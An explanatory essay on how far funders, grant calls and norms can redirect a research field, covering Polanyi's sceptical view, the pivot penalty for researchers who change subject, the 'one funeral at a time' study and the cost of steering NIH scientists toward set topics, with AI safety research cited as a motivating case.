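# How far funders, publication venues and norms can redirect a research field

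## What it means to redirect a research field

Redirecting, or steering, a research field means deliberately changing which questions its researchers work on from those they would otherwise have chosen. Governments, charitable foundations, journal editors, conference organisers and scientists themselves have all tried this. Their methods include grants for chosen topics, withdrawal of funding, bans, publication rules, prizes, and shared norms about which experiments not to do. The aim may be to increase work on a neglected disease or to stop work that looks dangerous. In artificial intelligence (AI), the aim is usually to change the balance of research. Some funders and researchers want safety research, which tries to make AI systems controllable and not dangerous, to grow relative to capability research, which tries to make them able to do more.

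### Polanyi's republic of science

Scientists have disagreed since at least the 1930s about whether outsiders can steer science at all. The classic sceptical statement is *The Republic of Science* (1962) by Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who had turned to philosophy. He compares scientists to a group of helpers who must finish a very large jigsaw puzzle quickly. If the organiser gives each helper a separate pile of pieces, almost nothing fits, because the matching pieces are in other people's piles. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another and each watches for the step that someone else's last piece has made possible. Polanyi argues that scientists do the same when they read each other's results and choose their next problem. In his view, nobody can plan the route to the finished picture because nobody knows what it looks like, and a group under one director can achieve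 only what the director could have thought of alone.

Practical benefits are harder still to foresee. In January 1945 Polanyi and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme, where someone asked them what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi concluded, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." His example of killing was the Soviet Union, which stopped genetics research for twenty-five years.

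He made exceptions for emergencies, when scientists might willingly turn to public tasks, and for the large amount of work in industrial and government laboratories. He wanted funders to follow scientific opinion by moving money from exhausted fields to growing ones.

Polanyi's historical evidence was a British episode of 1945 and 1946. The University Grants Committee, which distributed public money to universities, asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects for universities to take up. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and thought the result vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent the universities a letter recommending seven new schools of research. The chemists had wanted a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi was professor of physical chemistry, ever mentioned it to him. He concluded that a central authority cannot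 improve on what scientists do unprompted. The episode is weak evidence for this, because he describes no money, posts or penalties behind the letter. It shows that universities ignored advice, but not how they would have responded to an offer to pay for a chair.

The essay also treats two claims as one, though they need different evidence. The first is that nobody can foresee which research will prove valuable, which the relativity story supports. The second is that outsiders cannot move effort from one topic to another. Polanyi's own advice to funders counts against this second claim, since shifting money towards growing fields makes sense only if extra money produces extra work there. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes the warnings about economic influence seriously but prefers a more moderate form of the main conclusions, which seems right.

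### The case for directed research

The movement that Polanyi opposed also had a serious argument. J. D. Bernal's essay *The Social Function of Science* (1938) starts from hunger, disease and war. Bernal, a crystallographer and a Marxist, held that most of these evils were already avoidable and continued only because of outdated political and economic systems. He thought others, including diseases that nobody yet knew how to treat, might be overcome by well-funded research into their causes, and he considered denying money to such research only a step from starving people. He also wrote that scientists already subordinate themselves to a common purpose through advice rather than orders, so he did not simply believe in command.

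Sarewitz (2016), in *Saving Science*, makes a later version of the case using the American military. He attacks the doctrine of Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran US research in the Second World War, that progress comes from "the free play of free intellects". He argues that digital computers, jet aircraft and satellite navigation came from scientists whom the Department of Defense had directed to work on its own problems. The department paid for the science and also bought the clumsy early products. The first jet engines, in the 1940s, ran for only about a hundred hours between overhauls and used fuel far less efficiently than the piston engines of the day (by a factor of forty-five, according to Sarewitz). No airline would have kept their makers in business, but the Air Force and Navy paid for improvements for decades.

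His most instructive case is a campaign that changed what scientists worked on but had less success in directing them towards its goal. In the early 1990s Fran Visco, a lawyer who had had breast cancer, led a campaign for more research on the disease. The director of the National Cancer Institute told her group that the course of science was hard to influence because researchers themselves set the priorities. Through a budgeting accident, Congress gave $210 million to the Army instead. The Army let patients help choose the projects, and its first round funded work that other reviewers had turned down several times and that led to the drug Herceptin. Twenty years later, Visco was nevertheless frustrated. Researchers had rushed from one fashionable gene or protein to the next in pursuit of funding, and she thought they had gained more from the campaign than patients had.

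Stephen Curry's reply to Sarewitz, *Does science need to be saved* (2017), on the blog site Occam's Typewriter, listed breakthroughs that came from curiosity and that Sarewitz had left out, including antibiotics, plate tectonics, nuclear fission and the X-ray methods that revealed the structure of DNA. Both men list only successes, and it is impossible to compare directed research with free inquiry without also counting the projects of each kind that produced nothing.

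Alvin Weinberg, director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued in "Criteria for Scientific Choice" (1963, reprinted in *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*) that society will not pay for everything, so somebody must choose between fields, and if scientists refuse, legislators will do it for them. He thought experts could judge whether their field was ripe for progress and its people competent, but were badly placed to judge whether it deserved the money, because they would always find their own field important. For that, he wanted criteria from outside the field: its use to technology and society, and how much light it throws on neighbouring sciences. He applied these criteria only to expensive science. Small projects could score zero on all of them and still deserve support if competent people were doing them.

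Today's advocates of directing research concede a good deal to Polanyi. Mazzucato argues in *Mission-oriented innovation policies* (2018) that innovation has a direction as well as a rate, and that governments should set specific goals. But she also wants each goal to have a portfolio of projects, including some that will fail, and room for bottom-up experimentation. Foss complains in *Grand Challenges, Pasteur's Quadrant, and the Knowledge Problem* that the assumptions behind this programme have received little scrutiny.

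### How a researcher comes to a topic

Any instrument for redirecting a field has to act on the choices of individual researchers, who have many reasons for working on what they do. A doctoral student usually begins near the supervisor's own subject and spends years acquiring skills that are most useful there. Researchers choose some of the problems within their reach out of curiosity. They then need money, and *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) distinguishes funds that scientists compete for, typically by writing proposals, from funds they receive without competing, for example through block grants to their university. Other scientists judge the proposals in a competition (peer review), and they also judge the resulting papers. Hiring committees then read the list of papers. At each of these points, a researcher with an unfamiliar topic has to persuade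 people who know other topics better.

Employers can also redirect research, since a company or government laboratory can assign people to a problem. In the 1960s Alan Waterman, the first director of the US National Science Foundation, estimated that about 80 per cent of American money for basic research came from organizations with practical aims. In his essay, published in the same anthology as Weinberg's, he acknowledged that the figure was far from precise because it counted all basic research in industry and every university grant from an agency with a practical mission. Even so, Polanyi's free republic was at most a part of American science when Polanyi described it.

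*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) asked researchers to imagine receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million, lasting two to ten years, and to pick the two most important changes it would allow. "Pursue new directions" was among the choices in a third of 4,175 responses. The grants were hypothetical, but the responses suggest that many scientists would use extra money to do more of their current work, or to do it better. Funders' portfolios also tend to stay near existing themes. *Collaboration, Integration, and Thematic Exploration in European Framework Programmes* (2026), a study of the European Union's multi-year research programmes, found that new projects cluster closer to these themes than they would if placed at random.

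### Entry, switching, exit and relabelling

Suppose the number of papers on a topic rises from 100 a year to 150. Newcomers, such as doctoral students who have never worked on anything else, may have joined (entry), or established researchers may have moved over from another subject (switching). Exit may have slowed, with fewer people than usual retiring or leaving the topic. Researchers may also have continued their old work but described it in the new topic's vocabulary (relabelling).

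A chart of fifty extra papers doesn't show whether they came from new doctoral students, researchers switching from other subjects, or the relabelling of existing work. New doctoral students take years to train but may stay for a career. Switchers arrive sooner, but they leave a gap in their old subject and their work has lower impact after the move (the "pivot penalty"). Relabelled papers add no research to the topic and make the count misleading. These processes can also happen together. A topic could lose thirty papers a year as researchers leave, gain eighty through relabelling, and appear to be growing.

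To separate entry from switching, an analyst has to trace authors' earlier papers, and the result depends on how switching is measured. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) explains that some studies count how often a scientist changes topics, while others measure how far the new work is from the old, for instance by the overlap in cited references. A biologist who moves every year between closely related proteins switches often by the first measure but barely moves by the second.

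Relabelling is harder to detect because the people doing it write the project descriptions. Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, came close to detecting it by comparing what scientists promised with what they published. They used a text classifier to sort 26,510 European and American health projects into five kinds, from basic biomedical research to health policy, and sorted the resulting papers the same way. The EU had been asking for work closer to patients and health systems. In its 2007–2013 programme, the project descriptions were spread fairly evenly over most of the five kinds. In the next programme, fewer than 5 per cent were basic biomedical, and more than a third concerned health management and policy. The papers shifted in the same direction but less far, and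 a substantial share were still basic biomedical research.

Some of that gap may be relabelling. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues call grant proposals "strategic documents" because applicants shape them to fit a funder's priorities. The Good Science Project repeats a maxim among applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that a proposal should have three aims, two already achieved and one that nobody will ever attempt. But the gap could also arise because proposals and papers are different kinds of text, and because the classifier agreed with human experts on only 82 per cent of project descriptions. The safer conclusion is that project descriptions alone overstate how far a field has moved.

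Research also drifts for honest reasons after a grant is awarded. In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) matched 1.2 million papers to more than 90,000 NIH grants and found that 70 per cent of the papers fell into at least one scientific or disease category that their grant did not. Merging similar categories reduced the share to 58 per cent. Grants from targeted calls produced such papers slightly more often than other grants. A funder who pays for work on one disease will therefore get some work on others, although an extra category does not mean that the researchers abandoned the original topic. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers about such changes. They described lucky accidents, failed experiments, new collaborators and, for several malaria researchers, redeployment to COVID-19.

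### Count, share and the missing comparison

A topic's count is the amount of work it gets. Its share is that work as a fraction of the whole field. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented case of a funder who runs a ten-year programme for one topic:

| | Papers on the topic | Papers in the field | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Year before the programme | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Ten years later | 120 | 4,000 | 3% |

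The count has more than doubled and the share has dropped by two fifths. The count is probably what matters to patients with a rare disease, since faster growth in other fields doesn't make a treatment less useful. The share matters more when one kind of work has to keep pace with another, as AI safety research does with capability research.

Neither number measures the programme's effect, which depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. The same table is consistent with very different effects. If the topic would have kept its 5 per cent of the growing field, it would have reached 200 papers without the programme, and the programme has gone badly. If researchers were abandoning the topic and only 20 papers would have remained, the programme added 100.

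Funders make this problem worse when they choose well. If they follow Polanyi's recommendation and fund fields that are already growing, funding and growth will be correlated even where the funding had no effect.

### Judging an instrument

The most convincing answers come from quasi-experiments, in which something close to chance decided whom an instrument affected. For example, a funder may award grants in order of reviewers' scores until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are much alike, so the work of those who narrowly missed is a fair guide to what the winners would have done without the grant. The result holds best for applicants near the cutoff and does not reliably predict what would happen if the funder made the programme ten times larger.

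Before-and-after comparisons cover whole programmes and fields, but other things change over the same years, so a comparison group helps. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues had one in the European Research Council, which sets no topics. Over 80 per cent of its life-science projects were basic biomedical research in both periods, which makes it less likely that a general change of fashion explains the shift in the EU's targeted programmes. Historical cases, such as the Army's breast cancer programme, can show that something is possible and how people achieved it, but not how often such efforts succeed, particularly since historians and advocates tend to remember the striking cases.

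Four questions apply to every instrument, whatever the evidence: how much changed, whether the research itself changed or only its labels, whether the change lasted after the pressure ended, and what other work it displaced.

Most evaluations end when the programme does, so they can easily miss how long a change lasts. If a researcher takes up a topic for a three-year grant and then returns to earlier work, the redirection is short-lived. Myers (2019) argues in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* that altering research trajectories over longer periods may cost more than funders expect.

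Displacement can occur among funders as well as researchers. A column on the economics site VoxEU describes other funders spending less on a disease when a government spends more, and quotes an officer of the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, an American foundation: "when the NIH developed its translational science programs, we retired ours." The topic then gains less money than the government announced. People are scarcer than money, and Weinberg thought he could already see displacement among them in 1963. The US government paid for students to take a PhD in biology but not to qualify as doctors, and he suspected that this partly explained the country's shortage of doctors.

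## What a researcher loses by changing subject

Established researchers are usually at a disadvantage when they take up a new topic. They have to learn unfamiliar methods and literature, and most of the colleagues who know and trust their work belong to the old subject. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a "pivot penalty" across 25.8 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2015: the further a paper lay from its authors' earlier work, the less often it became one of the most cited in its field.

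### Measuring the size of a move

Hill and colleagues treat a paper's reference list as a record of the knowledge its authors drew on. For each author, they count how often the new paper cites each journal, and they make the same count for everything the author published in the previous three years. This gives two lists of numbers, *a* for the new paper and *b* for the earlier ones, with one entry per journal. Cosine similarity measures how well the two lists match in their proportions. It is 1 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 0 if the lists have no journal in common. Pivot size is one minus this similarity:

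pivot size = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The dot product *a* · *b* comes from multiplying the two entries for each journal and adding up the results. The length |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in *a*.

Suppose a biologist's papers of the last three years cited a cell biology journal 6 times, a virology journal 8 times and nothing else. Here are three papers the biologist might write next:

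| Next paper | Cell biology citations | Virology citations | Epidemiology citations | Pivot size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| More of the same | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial move | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.52 |
| Complete move | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

In the partial move, only virology appears in both lists, so *a* · *b* is 3 × 8 = 24. The lengths are 5 and 10, so the similarity is 24/50, or 0.48, and the pivot size is 0.52.

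Papers rarely have a pivot size near zero, because even researchers who don't change subject vary the journals they cite. When Hill and colleagues sorted papers into 22 broad fields, the average pivot size was about 0.5 for authors who stayed in fields they had worked in before and about 0.7 for those who entered a new one. For papers with several authors, Hill and colleagues averaged the authors' pivot sizes. They included only people with at least five publications, so they measured the penalty for researchers who already had a record to move away from.

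### How large the penalty is

Hill and colleagues count a paper as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5 per cent for its field and year. In the group of papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 per cent were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent in the group with the largest. Papers with the smallest pivots also received about 30 per cent more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest received about 55 per cent fewer.

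These figures cover only papers that a journal accepted, and papers with large pivots are also harder to publish. Among 1.07 million preprints (papers that authors post online before a journal accepts them) from 2015 to 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots had become published articles within five years, compared with only two thirds of those with the largest. If the same proportion held for the main sample, fewer than 1.5 in every 100 papers with the largest pivots would become published hits.

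Differences between researchers, such as weaker ones changing subject more often, account for perhaps a quarter of the penalty for large pivots. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing each researcher's papers only with that person's other papers. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025) reports that small pivots were 2.1 per cent more likely to be hits and large ones 1.8 per cent less likely. Those figures must be percentage points, since only 5 per cent of papers are hits. The gap between small and large pivots is therefore 3.9 points within a researcher's own work, compared with 5.2 points across papers in general.

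The penalty has also grown. Between 1970 and 2019, the link between pivot size and impact became more negative in 88 per cent of the 153 fields that Hill and colleagues examined. They don't settle why, but growing specialisation is a plausible reason, since an outsider now has more to learn before doing useful work. Results from the 1970s therefore probably make steering a field look easier than it is now.

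Inventors face the same penalty. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1.7 million US patents, using patent office technology codes in place of journals, and larger pivots were again associated with fewer highly cited patents. For publicly traded companies, they also examined how the share price moved on the day the patent was granted. Investors valued patents less when they were far from the inventor's earlier work, which makes it hard to attribute the penalty only to how academics cite each other.

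Papers with large pivots tended to cite combinations of journals that other scientists seldom cite together, a common measure of novelty, but they lacked a core of conventional combinations. Earlier research had found that the most successful papers rest mostly on familiar combinations and add a few unusual ones. In Physics World, Dashun Wang, who co-led the study, therefore advised researchers to anchor new work in the conventions of either the old field or the new one.

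### Two shocks: retractions and COVID-19

Comparing researchers with themselves does not fully isolate the effect of changing subject, because people may switch at bad moments. If their ideas have run out, for instance, their later papers would have been weak anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that moved researchers for reasons outside their control.

The first was the retraction of papers on which other scientists had built. When a journal withdraws a paper because its results are unreliable, researchers who relied on it have a reason to change subject. Starting from 13,455 retracted papers, Hill and colleagues identified 164,988 authors who had cited one of them before its retraction. They excluded anyone who had written a retracted paper, since the retraction might directly damage that person's reputation. The comparison group was 162,793 authors who had cited other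 papers from the same journal and year, matched on how much they had been publishing. The study used a difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group to remove trends common to both.

After the retractions, the affected researchers made larger pivots than the comparison group, and their new papers became hits less often. Hill and colleagues found this both among everyone who had cited a retracted paper and among the 18,505 who had cited one at least twice and so presumably depended on it more. This is the study's best evidence that moving itself lowers impact. But a retraction may also waste months of researchers' work or discredit a whole line of research, including papers by people who stay in it. The fall in hits reflects this damage as well as the move, and a scientist who moves because a funder offers money has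 not suffered comparable damage.

COVID-19 pulled researchers towards a topic rather than pushing them away from one. By May 2020, 4.5 per cent of new scientific papers were about the disease. The median pivot size was 0.82 for COVID-19 papers and 0.60 for others. Relabelling is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise, because a researcher who only added "COVID-19" to an abstract would have gone on citing much the same journals. In more than four fifths of fields, researchers who wrote COVID-19 papers were on average further into their careers than other authors in the field, and their earlier work had had more impact.

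Citations to 2020 papers had not yet had time to accumulate, so Hill and colleagues judged each paper by its journal, using the share of that journal's papers from the previous two decades that had become hits. On this measure, COVID-19 papers did better than others, as one would expect given the demand from journals. But the COVID-19 papers furthest from their authors' earlier work did worst, and so many authors had moved far that the penalty for doing so cancelled most of the advantage. Larger pivots went with lower impact in about 60 per cent of fields for COVID-19 papers, against about 90 per cent for other papers that year. Some of those fields had only a few dozen COVID-19 papers, so part of the difference may be noise.

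The pandemic shows that many established scientists will change subject within months if the reason is good enough. But it is a poor guide to what a funder can achieve, because few topics will ever matter so much to so many people at once. The data end in 2020, too early to show how many of these researchers stayed with their new subject.

### Funding, teams and career stage

If the penalty came from a lack of money or of the right collaborators, a funder could remove it by supplying them. Hill and colleagues checked several such explanations, and none fully explained the penalty.

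Teams on COVID-19 papers had 1.5 more members than was typical in their fields, and authors worked unusually often with people they had never published with. Larger teams and new collaborators were associated with higher impact, but within large teams and within teams that had new members, papers with larger pivots still had lower impact than papers with smaller ones. The penalty appeared among both younger and older researchers. It also appeared among papers that acknowledged a grant, which mostly involved small pivots. COVID-19 papers were less likely than others to acknowledge a grant at every pivot size, presumably because most authors changed subject before any funder could pay them to.

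These results don't show that support is useless, because the grants in the data were mostly for continuing a line of work, and Hill and colleagues did not study money given specifically to help someone retrain. Wang suggests that institutions offer protected time or pair newcomers to a field with established scholars in it. Both ideas are sensible, but the study includes no test of either. It does imply that researchers further from a topic will want more compensation for taking it up, so grants meant to move them would have to be larger.

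### Objections to the study

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had one evaluator assess an earlier version of the study, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*. The evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the work but raised several concerns (Kao and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*).

One weakness is that the analysis uses journals to stand in for subjects, and a researcher might cite different journals while working on the same question. The supplement to the *Nature* article repeats the analysis with 154 fields in place of some 40,000 journals, and a penalty still appears, although such broad categories miss most smaller moves. Journals are a poor measure of subject in a few fields. Ten fields show no penalty, and the three largest of them are branches of computer science. Researchers there publish mainly at conferences,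 and the database treats each year's conference as a new journal, so someone who attends the same conference every year can seem to be changing subject. The larger branches of computer science do show the usual penalty, but the exact pivot sizes are less reliable for AI research than for biology.

The evaluator also asked whether the rewards of a bold move simply come later. Hill and colleagues counted citations over two, five and ten years and found a similar penalty each time. That answers the question well for individual papers but less well for careers, because pivot size compares a paper only with its author's previous three years of work. A biologist who moves to epidemiology for good will make one or two large pivots and then, as the new papers accumulate, small ones. The penalty therefore reflects the move itself and does not measure how well the biologist does after five years in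 the new subject. Wang himself described changing direction as a disadvantage "at least initially".

A third concern is that journals may have changed what they prefer to publish, which matters mostly for the COVID-19 results. The measure of impact used there assumes that publication in a given journal meant the same in 2020 as in the previous two decades. It may not have, because editors that year were competing for papers on one disease.

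The first objection in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) is that the study does not explore the benefits of pivoting, and it is the hardest to answer. Physicists who moved into biology helped to found molecular biology. The benefits went largely to the field they joined, and a handful of such cases will barely change an average over millions of papers. A funder might reasonably accept many weaker papers to get work started on a neglected problem. Citations and patents can measure what the researcher loses, but not whether the loss was worth it to everyone else.

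### When a field loses its leader

A field can change who works in it instead of moving people already at work. The physicist Max Planck thought this was the usual way. He wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this claim on American biomedical research.

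Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. To define the subfields each had worked in, they took the papers from the scientist's laboratory in the last five years of life and used a PubMed algorithm to find the articles most similar in content to each paper. The algorithm compares subject keywords and the words in titles and abstracts, and does not use citations or collaborations. This gave 3,076 small subfields, which averaged about 76 articles each by the time of the death. For each subfield, they found comparison subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. For example, one match for a 1998 yeast paper by Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was a hepatitis C paper published in the same journal that year by a scientist who had finished his doctorate at almost the same time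 as Herskowitz.

Before the deaths, the two sets of subfields followed similar trends. Afterwards, relative to the comparison group, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent less in the affected subfields, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more. After five years, the non-collaborators' increase had made up for the co-authors' decline. Grants changed in the same way. The non-collaborators' output of papers in the most cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, but their output in the least cited half did not rise. The additional papers addressed the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and most of the growth came from papers that cited nothing from within the subfield.

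Stars did not seem to exclude outsiders by controlling money or journals. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grant proposals for the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders saw little point in challenging a dominant figure. This fits the finding that the rise was about 13 per cent where the star was in the more cited half and 4 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for the rest. Surviving colleagues may have been able to keep a subfield closed. Outsiders entered less where the star's co-authors held influential positions or where the subfield was tightly knit, but most of these differences are too imprecise to rely on.

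The result is compatible with the pivot penalty, even though the outsiders here write excellent papers. These subfields are tiny, and moving into one from a neighbouring part of biomedicine may involve only a small pivot. The outsiders also chose when and where to move, presumably because they had something to contribute, whereas researchers affected by a retraction had no such choice.

### Replacing people or persuading them

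The star-death study suggests that subfields change direction more by replacing people than by persuading them. The change came when the leader was gone and the leader's circle was publishing less, and little of the new work came from rivals already in the subfield. But most of the newcomers were established scientists from other subfields, not the new generation Planck described. Their arrival looks like replacement from inside the subfield, but somebody or something had persuaded them to change subject. Their total output did not rise, so the extra papers in one subfield replaced papers they would have written in another.

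Planck's stronger claim, that older scientists resist new ideas, has little support. Azoulay and colleagues cite several earlier studies that looked for such resistance to major new theories and found hardly any. Scientists who published on COVID-19 were older than average for their fields, which also counts against the claim. Established scientists do change subject when they see a good reason and nobody blocks them. A departure also doesn't give a funder control over what follows. The deaths opened subfields to outsiders, who decided which ideas to bring. All of this evidence comes from the life sciences, where research happens in many small groups. Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending it to fields that depend on very expensive equipment, where insiders may control access and choose their own successors.

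The pivot penalty does not cover new doctoral students, because they have no earlier research to depart from. They are the obvious people to train for a young topic such as AI safety, but even they are at a disadvantage if the topic belongs to a discipline other than the one they studied. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, examined 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 per cent of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different subject from that of their last degree. After allowing for grades, test scores and other characteristics, Xiang and colleagues found that a change of average size was associated with a 5.3 per cent lower chance of admission. This is a small drop, of 0.8 percentage points from an acceptance rate of 15 per cent, and is about the effect of a grade average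 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

Students admitted after changing subject also took longer to finish. At any given time, their rate of graduating was 10.7 per cent below that of students who had stayed in their subject, though they published about as much and were cited about as often. Xiang and colleagues do not claim that changing subject caused the delay, since students who change may differ in ways that the university's records do not capture. The comparison also covers only students who enrolled at one university. Still, these applicants had hardly any reputation or professional network to lose, so losing those things cannot be the only reason that changing discipline is difficult.

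The admission penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who published in the new field. This difference was statistically significant on the study's two alternative measures of distance, but not on its main one. If the difference is real, a young field that wants recruits from other disciplines needs established members who can vouch for them, and a very new field has few such members.

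## Grants with a set topic: the National Institutes of Health

When scientists change subject, their work usually has somewhat less impact (the pivot penalty), so a funder who wants people to take up a new topic generally has to pay them to do it. Funders usually do this through targeted grants, which are offered only for a topic the funder has set. The most detailed evidence on what such grants achieve comes from the NIH, the world's largest funder of biomedical research. More than 80 per cent of its budget goes to researchers outside its own laboratories, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges report *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026).

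### Who chooses the topic

The NIH consists of 27 institutes and centres, most of which deal with a disease or a group of diseases. Scientists applying for a grant normally propose their own project, on almost any topic related to health. A panel of other scientists scores the proposal, and the institute responsible for the disease decides whether to fund it.

In a request for applications (RFA), an institute describes the research it wants, sets money aside for a single competition and convenes a separate panel to judge the applications. The economist Kyle Myers puts the usual sum at $2 million to $3 million, for topics as narrow as brain tumours in children. Scientists whose proposals are rejected can revise them and submit them to the open competition.

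NIH staff told Myers that the topics come from Congress and from the staff's own search for "portfolio gaps", subjects on which the NIH has no active grants. Members of Congress use the annual spending bills to ask for research on particular diseases, often after lobbying by patients' groups. NIH staff tend to combine these requests with the gaps they have found. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress asked for work on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call that also covered drug-resistant bacteria. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, think set topics work best when a funder can specify what it wants, as a defence department often can. Because health research may take decades to produce benefits, they doubt that NIH officials can usually pick the most promising areas in advance.

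The NIH has recently moved away from calls on specific topics. Lorsch (2026), in *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape*, counts more than 800 open funding opportunities of all kinds at the start of 2025 and fewer than 500 at the end. Lorsch, who oversees the agency's outside grants, argues that narrow calls made scientists tailor their ideas to fit, and that some attracted no applications. The agency now also posts subjects of interest as "Highlighted Topics" (NIH, *Introducing Highlighted Topics*, 2025), and scientists who work on them apply through the general competitions. The NIH still steers research by topic, because it has published a list for each institute of topics that the institute may consider in funding decisions, according to *NIH Funding Policy Updates and Considerations* (2026), a notice from Washington University in St. Louis. The right topic can therefore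 improve an applicant's chances even where no institute has promised a fixed sum for it.

### Measuring the distance to a call

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research direction. He combined NIH application records from the 2000s with the scientists' publications. About 140,000 people could have applied to the requests for applications (RFAs) he studied, which gave him 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and an RFA. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to a given RFA.

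To measure how close scientists already were to a call, Myers compared the NIH's description of the research with the abstracts of their earlier papers. He used the PubMed algorithm with which Azoulay and colleagues defined the subfields of scientists who had died. It first gives each topic *j* in a document *x* a weight:

w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j))

Here λ depends on how often the topic occurs in the document, and f is how common the topic is across all documents. The similarity of documents *a* and *b* is the sum, over every topic, of the two weights multiplied together:

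similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b)

Multiplying the two square roots gives 1/f, so sharing a rare topic counts for much more than sharing a common one. With λ held equal, a shared topic found in 1 document in 1,000 adds 250 times as much to the similarity as one found in 1 in 4. Two papers are therefore barely more similar for both using mice, but much more similar for studying the same rare parasite.

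According to the summary in the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 per cent of scientists closest to a grant's topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. Larger sums also drew more applicants, but made far less difference.

### How applicants weigh money, rivals and distance

Comparisons like this understate how much scientists care about money, because a large pot attracts rivals and each rival reduces everyone else's chances. A scientist might want the money badly and still stay away because too many others will apply. Myers therefore treated RFAs as economists treat markets that firms may enter. In his model, scientists apply if the award they can expect is worth more than the cost of entering, and that cost rises with distance from the topic. The equation he estimated has this form:

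chance of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × purse + δ × expected rivals + other factors

The purse is the total amount of money the NIH has set aside for the call for applications. The other factors include fixed differences between scientists, such as the tendency of some to apply to almost every call.

Myers could see how many people applied but not how many rivals each scientist had expected, so he estimated that number. He first predicted everyone's chance of applying, using only the similarity of their work to the topic and the money on offer. For each scientist, he then added up everyone else's predicted chances and used the total in the full equation as the expected number of rivals. The method assumes that one scientist's closeness to a topic affects another's decision only by making the first more likely to compete. Two close colleagues who planned their applications together would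 violate that assumption, although Myers heard nothing from applicants to suggest that this was common.

In one version of the model in Myers's appendix, increasing the purse by one standard deviation (a usual measure of how widely values spread) raised the chance of applying by 2.4 in 10,000 when he ignored rivals and by 4.1 in 10,000 when he included them. One standard deviation more similarity raised it by 17.5 in 10,000. The purse would therefore have to grow by a little over four standard deviations (17.5 divided by 4.1) to make up for one standard deviation less similarity.

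### The price of a small move

Myers concludes that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding, or an extra $1 million a year according to the abstract of the 2018 working paper. The fourfold figure appears in both that abstract and the appendix to the published article. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduces the abstract in its post *The elasticity of science* (2018).

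One standard deviation is a short distance. Myers illustrates it with researchers who have just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a dengue vaccine in the same species. A DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV is one standard deviation further away, at about the average distance between an NIH applicant's old and new work. According to the estimate, researchers would need four times the funding to be as happy with the DNA vaccine project as with the dengue one, even though both involve developing virus vaccines in rhesus monkeys.

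His other figures are consistent with this one. In his lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) gives the "elasticity of science" as about 0.1, meaning that 1 per cent more money buys a change of about 0.1 per cent in similarity. A fourfold increase in money (300 per cent more) therefore buys a change of about 30 per cent. Myers wrote in his 2019 essay that scientists would expect roughly $4 million for a change of that size, which is about an extra $1 million a year over a four-year grant.

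Some accounts give a much lower price. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, describes scientists as willing to change course for an award about 65 per cent larger, although it also repeats the $1 million figure. The lower number is probably the premium that the NIH's targeted competitions already offered over its open ones, counting both larger awards and better odds of winning. The targeted awards themselves were only 8 to 22 per cent larger, depending on the comparison in Myers's appendix. The NIH could pay so little extra because most applicants already worked close to the topic. The fourfold figure is the estimated price of moving a scientist a full standard deviation, and it was no lower in the published article than in the working paper.

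Suppose a funder wants 100 laboratories to work on a topic for four years. An ordinary NIH award in Myers's data cost about $400,000 in its first year, which gives these rough extra costs on top of ordinary grants:

| What the funder pays for | Extra per laboratory per year | Extra for 100 laboratories per year | Extra over four years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
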